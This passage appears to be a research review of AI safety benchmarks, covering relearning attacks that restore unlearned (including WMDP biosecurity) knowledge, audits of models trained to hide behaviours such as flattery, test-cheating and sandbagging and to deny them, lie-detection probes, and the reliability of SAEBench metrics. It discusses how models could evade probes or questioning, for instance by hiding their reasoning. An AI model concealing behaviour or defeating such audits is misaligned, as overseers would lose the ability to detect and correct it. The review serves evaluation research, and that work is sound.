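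### A ranking that depends on one column

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight methods on TOFU, using a small Llama model and 27 tuning trials per method. They based the ranking on the harmonic mean of the forgetting, privacy and utility scores, and repeated it without the privacy score in an appendix.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
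| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

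GradDiff comes last in the first ranking and first in the second. The second ranking rewards forgetting without limit, which favours methods that forget more than the retrained model they are supposed to imitate. It can't be right, because it puts six methods above that model. (The paper prints 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47.)

For the first ranking, Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer who needs to unlearn wouldn't have a retrained model to measure privacy against. That is realistic, but they tuned every method towards the score that rewards overshooting and then penalised the overshoot. GradDiff might have done much better with gentler settings. SimNPO's win is therefore weak evidence that it is the best method, and Dorna and colleagues warn that the choice of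 ranking procedure can change the order. Neither ranking includes a stress test, so a method can come first even if it withstands no attacks.

No general successor seems to have replaced the framework in 2026. *RA²* (2026), a paper on a new method, still describes it as the project that consolidates the field. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) builds a similar pipeline, with its own robustness tests, for models that also process images. *K-Bench* (2026) compares thirteen methods in models that act as agents. Some of these methods leave the weights unchanged and filter the model's input, reasoning or activations, which preserves the model's other abilities but may only suppress the answer.

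### How a relearning attack works

To run a relearning attack, a tester has to choose what data to fine-tune on, how long to train, what to measure afterwards and what to compare the result with. The comparison is the hardest part, because a model that gives the answers after being fine-tuned on them may have learned them again from that data.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearned knowledge remains in the weights by splitting the facts into two parts. The developer unlearns all of them, then the attacker fine-tunes the model on one part and tests it on the other. The facts are chosen so that learning some doesn't help with the rest. For instance, the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another. If accuracy on the second part returns, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. *Unlearning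 or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) similarly fine-tunes on text that is related to the test questions but doesn't answer them.

| | Deeb and Roger | Hu and colleagues | Dorna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 628 facts from the forget set | Part of the forget set, or public text on related subjects | The whole forget set |
| Length | Up to 6 epochs, at six learning rates | Varied | 1 epoch |
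| Test | 157 other facts | Missing names and titles, or free answers | The forget set |
| Reference | The original model after the same fine-tuning | The model before and after unlearning | The retrained model after the same fine-tuning |

Deeb and Roger tested GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with settings that reduced retain-set accuracy by at most 5 per cent. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack on facts the attack did not train on, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. On three sets of facts from pretraining, including a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent. The attack also restored most of the accuracy lost in the RMU model that Li and colleagues released.

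The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attack's success because it doesn't subtract guessing. If the original model scored 60 per cent on four-option questions, random guessing would score 25 per cent, giving a recovery rate of 42 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent would still mean that the attack had restored about 79 per cent of the accuracy above chance.

Facts learned by fine-tuning behaved differently. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35 per cent for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers. A control model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same attack, so the attack itself teaches almost nothing about the untouched facts. If the original model answered nearly every birthday question correctly, the models unlearned with GradDiff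 and with wrong answers did about as badly after the attack as the control, so these two methods may have removed the facts. TOFU and MUSE also teach their facts by fine-tuning, so success on them may overstate how well a method would remove knowledge from pretraining, but Deeb and Roger tested only one such dataset.

### What related text can bring back

Hu and colleagues' attack needs less from the attacker. In one test on TOFU, they used gradient ascent to unlearn an author, fine-tuned the model on forget-set questions that didn't mention a particular book by that author, and then asked for the book's title. The model produced it more than 70 per cent of the time if the unlearning had been light. Recovery became harder with more unlearning, and relearning for more than 40 steps also lowered the success rate.

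The relearning attack on WMDP fine-tuned unlearned models on general paragraphs, written from public articles, that contained no answers to the test questions. GPT-4 then rated the models' free answers to 70 questions, with the answer options removed, on a scale from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning. Unlearning with LoRA lowered its score to 1.67 with gradient ascent, 1.09 with GradDiff and 1 with NPO. Relearning raised these scores to 5.2, 5.2 and 5.08.

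Some of that rise may not be recovered knowledge. Unlearning with gradient ascent had left the model producing garbled text, and fine-tuning on almost any fluent paragraphs might repair its grammar and raise the judge's scores somewhat. A small experiment with lists of names tested how much the subject of the fine-tuning text matters. The model had learned that "Mark" follows "Anthony" and then unlearned it. Fine-tuning on English text that ended with "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while other English names restored it 20 per cent of the time and gibberish 9 per cent. Related text was far more effective, but even gibberish had some effect, so a relearning test needs a control that uses unrelated text.

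Hu and colleagues easily restored the multiple-choice answers of a model unlearned with RMU, but could not get the model to complete sentences about the forgotten material. Fine-tuning worked much better if the attacker knew which layer RMU had altered.

### Weak measures of progress

Relearning attacks change the model, but Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that the benchmarks fail even against ordinary questions. They found that 82 per cent of the 72 papers they reviewed from 2024 tested forgetting and retention on separate sets of questions. A method can do well on such a test by learning to recognise which set a question belongs to.

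They tested this by mixing the forget and retain sets. On TOFU, they put a question about a forgotten author and one about a remembered author in the same prompt. A model trained to say "I don't know" tended to refuse both. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forget-set questions, also usually refused both, though it answered both in one example. On WMDP, they took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data. The original model generally did slightly better, since the new option was easy to rule out. The accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU dropped by about 28 points, to near chance.

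Thaker and colleagues' second objection is that methods can exploit the format of the questions. A filter that blocks any exchange containing a forgotten author's full name scores between 99.7 and 100 per cent on TOFU's forget sets and makes no mistakes on the retain sets. ECO's classifier relied on the word "college", which appeared in an introductory phrase that the test software added to many MMLU questions but no WMDP ones. When Thaker and colleagues removed the phrase, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37 per cent, worse than guessing.

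Dorna and colleagues partly answer the charge of fitting to the test. They argue that a developer asked to delete particular records knows exactly what to delete and may reasonably check and adjust the result on those records. This defence applies to TOFU and MUSE, but not to WMDP, whose questions represent a much larger body of knowledge. Even for TOFU and MUSE, it doesn't cover other ways of asking about the same facts, so they replaced TOFU's training questions with reworded ones. They also acknowledge the weakness of existing benchmarks as a limitation of their own work and say that the split between forget and retain sets needs more scrutiny.

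Later work addresses some of this criticism. *RA²* tries to preserve a model's answers to harmless questions closely related to the forgotten subject. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests whether a model can still reach a forgotten fact by reasoning through several others. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) runs varied prompt attacks on five methods, including RMU, NPO and SimNPO, and reports the highest accuracy that any attack achieves. This worst case is a better guide to safety than an average because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

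### Whether newer methods withstand the attacks

The available evidence suggests that methods built to resist relearning mostly resist particular versions of it. RepNoise adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text so that fine-tuning can't easily restore them. Deeb and Roger attacked a model supplied by RepNoise's developers, trying a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than in their other tests, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also note that TAR's developers showed it is vulnerable to lightweight fine-tuning methods such as LoRA. A suite whose attack had fixed settings would have missed the RepNoise failure, and one that used only full fine-tuning would have missed TAR's.

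Dorna and colleagues' relearning scores show a similar pattern across a broader group of methods, including SimNPO, AltPO and UNDIAL as well as the older ones. Even when measured by extraction strength, many of the unlearned models regained the facts faster than the retrained model did. The scores are averages over all the unlearned models, so they don't show which method best resisted relearning.

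Researchers still compare new methods mainly on the standard scores. *GROM* (2026), which edits the weights in one step, got a combined MUSE score of 55.93 for news, ahead of SimNPO's 49.81, with a privacy leakage of only −3.80. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP accuracy than RMU on two models and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU. RMU's scores also looked good until someone fine-tuned the model, and these results don't show whether either new method would withstand relearning.

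Deeb and Roger's attack can't prove that facts were removed either, although a high recovery rate does show that unlearning failed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some facts might not expose the others, so a low recovery rate shows only that this attack failed.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can avoid the problem by never training on the unwanted text. Deeb and Roger called this impractical because pretraining datasets are so large. Li and colleagues objected that users could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning.

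For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times better than existing methods applied after training. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering doesn't protect a model that can search the web.

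A model pretrained on filtered data is close to the retrained model that WMDP lacks. It has to learn the filtered material from scratch, so the amount of fine-tuning it needs is a natural baseline for an unlearned model. If the unlearned model learns the material in far fewer steps, it was probably recovering knowledge it still had. Adding such a baseline to any current suite would take a lot of compute, because someone has to pretrain the model. Filtering also doesn't help a developer who receives a deletion request after training, which is the case that TOFU and MUSE were designed for.

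## Benchmarks for detecting lies and hidden behaviour, with questioning the model as the baseline

Unlearning can accidentally leave facts hidden in a model. Other benchmarks use models that researchers have deliberately trained to conceal something, such as a secret word or a bias towards one country's interests, and test whether a detector can find it. Many proposed detectors read the model's activations. The obvious alternative is to question the model, so these benchmarks compare tools that use its internals with tools that use only its text or ask it questions.

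### The gain from internal access

The comparison can be written as a difference:

gain = score with access to internals − best score from text alone

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that outside auditors can generally only send prompts to an unreleased model and read the answers, without access to its internals. If a method that uses internals outperforms questioning the model, that is a reason to give auditors more access. Parrack and others (2025) measured deception probes this way, and Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, cite that work as evidence that probes can match or beat text-only monitors.

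The choice of baseline can determine whether tools that use activations appear to help. In one part of the AuditBench benchmark, an AI agent had to identify the hidden behaviours of 14 models. It succeeded in 40.2 per cent of its attempts by chatting with them. When it also had one of five tools that used activations, it succeeded in 46.9 per cent on average, 6.7 points more. But with the best text-only tool it succeeded in 86.6 per cent, so the average for the activation tools was 39.7 points lower. The gap would be smaller for the best of the five, but that tool would still do worse than the best text-only one.

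### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge and deny having it.

| Model | Secret | How the secret shows |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word such as "gold" | The model gives hints about the word but never writes it |
| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | The model follows the instruction but won't reveal it |
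| User gender | Whether the user is male or female | The model's advice suits that gender |

An auditor, a smaller language model, receives one exchange and the output of one tool, then guesses the secret. The text-only tools include prefilling, which starts the model's answer with words like "My secret is:", and user sampling, which makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The internal tools include sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents and the logit lens, which turns activations from a middle layer into likely next words.

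When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling let the auditor identify the side constraint and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. Guessing would get the gender right half the time. The internal tools also beat the transcript alone, but by a smaller margin. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so there is little to find in its activations. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models, whose training strongly suppresses the secret English word.

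As a useful control, the benchmark applies the internal tools to the original model, as it was before learning the secret. In this control, the auditor did no better than with the transcript alone, except for a slight improvement on the side constraint, which the original model could partly decode.

In an earlier draft, the internal tools looked much better on the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues had trained those models almost entirely on conversations about the secret, which biased their activations towards it. When they later mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the apparent gain from internal access shrank, even though the tools had not changed.

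### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes that kind of variation. Its 14 behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behaviour into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations that demonstrate it, and half from 40,000 documents that describe it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either by imitating good denials (supervised training) or with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions and made them rarer.

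The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with a model, using at most one extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if a judge finds the right answer among the ten. The investigator runs 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Across all 56 models, plain chat succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. Prefilling, user sampling and text completion (asking the model to continue raw text with no chat format) did no better when the agent wrote its own inputs. The three best tools were "scaffolded" versions of these, in which a helper model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results. Scaffolded text completion reached 58.0 per cent, user sampling 53.2 and prefilling 51.6. Steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3 per cent, because steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour.

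The averages hide large differences between the training methods:

| Training | Internal tools, on average, compared with plain chat | Scaffolded text-only tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, supervised denials | 6.7 points better | Up to 86.6% |
| Documents, KTO | 3.5 points worse | Up to 82.6% |
| Conversations, supervised denials | About the same | Modest improvement on plain chat |
| Conversations, KTO | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better than plain chat |

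Judging by its overall score, scaffolded text completion must have averaged only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. It probably does better on the others because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write more of them when asked to continue raw text. A model with real hidden behaviour would not usually have been trained on 40,000 documents describing it. Later methods also depend on how the model was trained. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which compares a fine-tuned model with a reference model, reports large improvements on the document-trained models and scores near the baseline on the rest.

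The scores also depend on how well the agent uses each tool. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE tool returned latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. The scaffolded tools also had an advantage, because the agent could give them a hint about what to look for, while the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle (a language model trained to describe activations in words) worked from 50 generic prompts. These internal tools might do better with better prompts, so the negative gain applies only to the versions tested.

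A newer method, introduced in *Introspection Adapters* (2026), requires access to the model's weights but gets its evidence from the model's own answers to questions. It trains a small addition to the weights that makes the model report what it has learned. In that paper's own runs, the investigator succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, against 53 per cent with the next-best method and 44 per cent with the best method that reads internals.

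### Lie detectors

A lie detector has the narrower task of deciding whether a particular statement is a lie. Most of this work defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reported that its widely used probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

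Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar and others (2025), tests lie detectors on several kinds of lie, some prompted and some trained in. In one setting, a model gives wrong answers to a user who claims to be building a biological weapon. In another, a trained model denies knowing the user's gender. According to Cooney and colleagues, both activation probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities performed close to chance in many settings. EleutherAI, whose researchers competed, reports that the benchmark inspired the leaderboard for a lie-detection competition in July 2026, in which 19 teams took part.

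Cooney and colleagues then compared prompted and trained-in lies directly. They trained 13 models to reason openly about a hidden behaviour in their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) but deny it in the answer. The scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
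|---|---|---|
| Probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception* | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold, which was set on ordinary chat and no longer separated the trained-in lies from honest answers. Both probes still tended to rank these lies above honest answers, each with an AUROC of 0.75.

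A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. If text-only methods are allowed to use the chain of thought, the gain from internals is therefore 0.65 − 0.82 = −0.17. If they are not, the best text-only method in this comparison is the classifier on unrelated questions, and the gain is 0.65 − 0.50 = +0.15. The experiment favours the model that read the chain of thought, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the cases in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

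Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a larger probe on about 153,000 transcripts and tested it, with the reasoning removed, on eight models that deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Reading only the transcript can't do better than chance on these denials, because the same words can be a lie from one model and honest from another. The probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, about 0.41 above chance. Asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies did about as well, at 0.913.

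*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) found that models detected lies better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. A benchmark that asks only "Did you lie?" would therefore understate the baseline, as an untuned BM25 did in retrieval. With simple prompts, the largest model tested, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. A smaller model fine-tuned to detect lies reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie it had trained on but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than prompting the same model.

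Text-only detectors can also score well by recognising models' styles instead of detecting deception. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, which tested a text-only detector for models deliberately underperforming. It caught 89 per cent of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2 per cent when they came from the same one. A baseline with this fault would make the gain from using a model's internals look too small.

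### Whether the trained models are really lying

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that many of these labels are unreliable. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Fine-tuning mostly shapes behaviour, so a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, without any intention to mislead her. A model told to play a dishonest character may be writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

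They also looked at an earlier version of the biological weapons setting in Liars' Bench. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter, as the benchmark expected, but then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting the project, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

If the objection is right, a probe that doesn't fire on a reflex may be working correctly, and its low score reflects a flaw in the benchmark. The trained models could also make internal tools look better than they are, since narrow fine-tuning can leave obvious traces in the activations, as it did in the first Taboo models. Or they could make text-only tools look better than they are, if the training taught the model to deny its secret only in ordinary chat. The objection therefore doesn't show whether the measured gain is too high or too low.

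Liars' Bench drops the requirement of intent and counts any statement the model believes to be false. This partly helps, but Smith and colleagues reply that someone still has to establish what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues tested beliefs indirectly. They asked a model that supposedly knew its user was a woman to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. Their better version of the model used the right gender in 78 per cent of such tests, compared with 49 per cent for the male-user version from Liars' Bench. They acknowledge that this approach is circular, because proving a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection. The benchmark therefore leaves out lies that nobody can yet detect.

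Sheshadri and colleagues vary the training methods and recommend against trusting a tool that works only on models trained with one of them. They concede that all their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour arose more gradually. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, to check whether they had the behaviour at all. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the untrained model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor that finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little to find.

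The most direct reply is to use models that no researcher trained to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese models that often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently hold the knowledge. The researchers showed two Qwen3 models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. The models' judgements were nearly as accurate as those of an uncensored model. Linear probes again failed to improve on questioning, doing worse on the larger model and about equally well on the smaller one. The smaller model did badly when asked to confess directly, admitting to errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

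That result makes it less likely that artificial training alone explains why questioning works so well. But developers also trained in the political censorship, and a model that repeats an official line need not be pursuing a goal of its own. Its answers may be closer to a reflex than to the strategic deception that worries Smith and colleagues.

### If models reveal less in text

A future model might reason without writing its steps down, or write them in a form that people can't read. Detectors that read the chain of thought would then get worse, and the measured gain from using the model's internals would rise even if no probe had improved. For example, if a probe stays at 0.65 while the text-only baseline falls from 0.82 to 0.50, the probe goes from 0.17 below the baseline to 0.15 above it, but still misclassifies about a third of cases. Benchmarks should report the probe's own score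 next to the gain, and separate three text-only baselines: reading the answers, reading both the answers and the reasoning, and questioning the model.

Questioning may remain useful for longer than reading the model's reasoning, since it still worked in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests after they removed the reasoning. In another of their tests, a hint led models to change answers they had previously given consistently. The probe beat questioning on the smallest Qwen3.5 model and two Nemotron models, but both methods were nearly perfect on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. However, none of these models had been trained against that particular measurement, and a model that learned to control the probabilities of its replies could make the questioning baseline useless. Conversation can also reveal behaviour without a confession, as in AuditBench, where plain chat reliably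 exposed flattery and self-promotion because the models kept doing both.

Internal tools do not necessarily outperform questioning when a model reveals less. KTO training made the AuditBench models confess less often, and the internal tools then did worse than plain chat on average. Less revealing text would also make the benchmarks harder to build. Cooney and colleagues used the chain of thought to confirm that their models held the hidden belief, and Smith and colleagues warn that labels based on stated reasoning count every unspoken deception as honest. Without readable reasoning, researchers would lose a strong baseline and one of their main ways of knowing which answers are lies.

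## Whether the scores can tell methods apart

A benchmark with strong baselines still can't rank methods if its scores are too noisy or measure the wrong thing. A useful metric has to be repeatable, giving nearly the same score when the same method is tested again. It has to be sensitive enough that a real difference between two methods changes the score by more than the noise does. It also has to agree with ground truth, so that the better method scores higher. A metric can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, the number of words in a steered answer is repeatable and differs between methods, but it doesn't measure whether the steering worked.

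In May 2026, Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, published an audit of its metrics for all three properties. He left out the feature absorption metric, which diagnoses one specific fault, and the unlearning metric, which needs chat models.

### Five runs on one SAE

To measure repeatability, Chanin took one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, and ran each evaluation on it five times with different random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in an evaluation, such as which latents a language model has to explain. The SAE never changed, so any variation in its scores was noise.

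| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation (s) | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
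| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies to a researcher who runs a metric once on each of two SAEs. If each score has a standard deviation of s, the variances add, so the difference between the scores has a variance of 2s² and a standard deviation of s√2. If s were known exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 × s√2 in only 5 per cent of comparisons. But Chanin had to estimate s from five runs, which leaves four degrees of freedom, so the multiplier comes from the t distribution and rises to 2.776:

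smallest reliable difference = t × s × √2 = 2.776 × s × 1.414 ≈ 3.93 s

For sparse probing with one latent, s is 0.009 and the threshold is 0.035. If one SAE scores 0.72 and another 0.75, the gap of 0.03 is too small to show that the second is better. For TPP with 50 latents deleted, two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the whole score to show that one is better.

The noise also depends on the SAE. On three other public SAEs, s for one-latent sparse probing was between 0.003 and 0.006, which gives thresholds of about 0.012 to 0.024. Repeating the evaluation helps too. With S runs per SAE, the threshold is t × s × √(2/S), where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. That works out at 2.27 s for three runs and 1.46 s for five, or about 0.020 and 0.013 for one-latent sparse probing. (Chanin's paper prints lower multipliers, 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from its own formula.)

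### Checkpoints and close variants

To test sensitivity, Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each at two levels of sparsity, for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 checkpoints. A quality metric should generally improve as an SAE trains. Sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score all generally improved.

SCR and TPP sometimes fell during training, so a researcher who trusted those scores would have concluded that training damages SAEs. When the evaluation deleted ten latents, SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs, in one case by 0.065 per billion tokens. Over the whole run after warm-up, that SAE lost about 0.09, three times the smallest reliable difference. TPP improved with ten latents deleted but fell on all four SAEs with 50 or more deleted.

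Chanin then tried a harder case, closer to what researchers usually compare. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting, each from three random seeds. For each of 34 scores, he divided the variance into the part between variants, the part between training seeds of the same variant and the part between checkpoints of the same run. The share due to the variants is

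V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

He counted a share above 0.20 as reliable, because pure noise exceeded it in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations. Only seven of the 34 scores passed. Four were basic training statistics: three measures of reconstruction and the fraction of latents that ever activate. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's combined score. For one-latent sparse probing, the variant accounted for 5 per cent of the variance and the training seed for 71 per cent.

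The variants may have been about equally good, in which case a metric that showed no difference was correct. But anyone who trained each variant once and picked the top score would still have concluded that one was best. For nine of the 34 scores, a different variant came first with every seed, which is about as many scores as one would expect if the variants were equal.

Sae-probes did best of the metrics that measure more than reconstruction. It uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the older sparse probing test, and tunes each probe's settings by cross-validation. But a probe uses only the latents' activations, so it can't detect when their directions have become useless for editing the model. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that each latent pointed in some other latent's direction, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

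### Artificial data with known features

Repeated runs and checkpoints can't show whether a higher score means a better SAE, because nobody knows a real model's true features. *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, gets round this by generating artificial activations from features chosen in advance:

1. Each of 16,384 features gets a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions.
2. For each sample, the generator decides which features are active. The commonest have a probability of 40 per cent and the rarest 0.05 per cent, and some tend to occur together.
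3. A hierarchy then switches some of them off. Most features belong to trees, such as animal, dog and golden retriever. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and no two children of the same parent can be active at once.
4. Each remaining feature gets a random strength, and the activation is their sum, a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b, where dᵢ is a feature's direction, cᵢ its strength and b a constant vector.

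About 34 features are active in an average sample. An SAE with 4,096 latents takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one H100 GPU, so researchers can train with several seeds. They score each SAE against the known features. One metric, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. Another, F1, measures whether each latent is active on the same samples as its feature.

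When the true features are known, researchers can also see why a method scores well. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the artificial activations better than any other design but recovered the features poorly. When the developers used fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features even less well, apparently because they were exploiting the overlaps. On a real model, a researcher would have seen only the excellent reconstruction. Reconstruction scores separated Chanin's close variants most reliably, but they can favour an SAE that recovers the features poorly.

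For the audit, Chanin built versions of three SAEBench tests for this data and compared their rankings of 35 SAEs with the ranking by MCC. Sparse probing with 16 latents agreed fairly well with MCC, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 on features that the SAEs were wide enough to learn. TPP with ten latents deleted had a correlation of −0.03. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with ten latents deleted and −0.64 with 500. Even with ten deleted, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The audit can't cover automated interpretability and RAVEL because they need real language.

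*SynthSAEBench* describes itself as a lower-bound test. Its activations are sums of fixed directions, which is what SAEs assume. The paper argues that a design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing shows only that a design works when the assumption is true. A language model may represent some concepts in other ways, and nobody knows how many features it has or how they are related.

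Failing the benchmark isn't quite conclusive either. On average, a feature's closest neighbour in the benchmark has a cosine similarity of about 0.15. By the paper's calculation, that similarity would be below 0.1 for ten trillion features in a model with 6,000 dimensions. A design that does badly mainly because features overlap might therefore do better on a large model than on the artificial data. Still, the benchmark reproduces SAEBench's best-known pattern, in which Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents despite poor reconstruction.

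### What a small gain is worth

SAE designs mostly improve through small changes, such as a different sparsity penalty, and Chanin points out that later work builds on whichever version won. If the winning margin was smaller than the noise, the new design's paper didn't show that it was better, and later work may be building on an improvement that doesn't exist.

The thresholds in the table are also too low for comparing methods, because they account for noise in evaluation but not in training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the one-latent probing score had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three training runs. With two degrees of freedom, the same formula gives a smallest reliable difference of about 0.16 between two SAEs trained once each. Three runs give only a crude estimate of the standard deviation, so the true threshold could be much lower. Still, if each design was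 trained only once, a gain of 0.02 on this metric is very weak evidence that one is better.

SAEBench can help a researcher choose between SAE designs that differ a lot, provided she ignores SCR and TPP, but it is of little use for refining a single design. Across Chanin's BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the more informative metrics broadly agreed on the ranking, with an average correlation of 0.44. Across the four close variants, the average correlation was 0.08.

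### How well LLM judges agree with people

In steering benchmarks, much of the uncertainty comes from the judge. Stanford NLP checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings in AxBench against those of five people, who each scored 30 steered answers. Yang and colleagues, whose SteerScope benchmark uses the same judge, report a correlation of 0.58 between the judge and the people, and 0.57 among the people. GPT-4o-mini therefore predicted one person's ratings about as well as another person's ratings did, but neither predicted them very well, since a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation.

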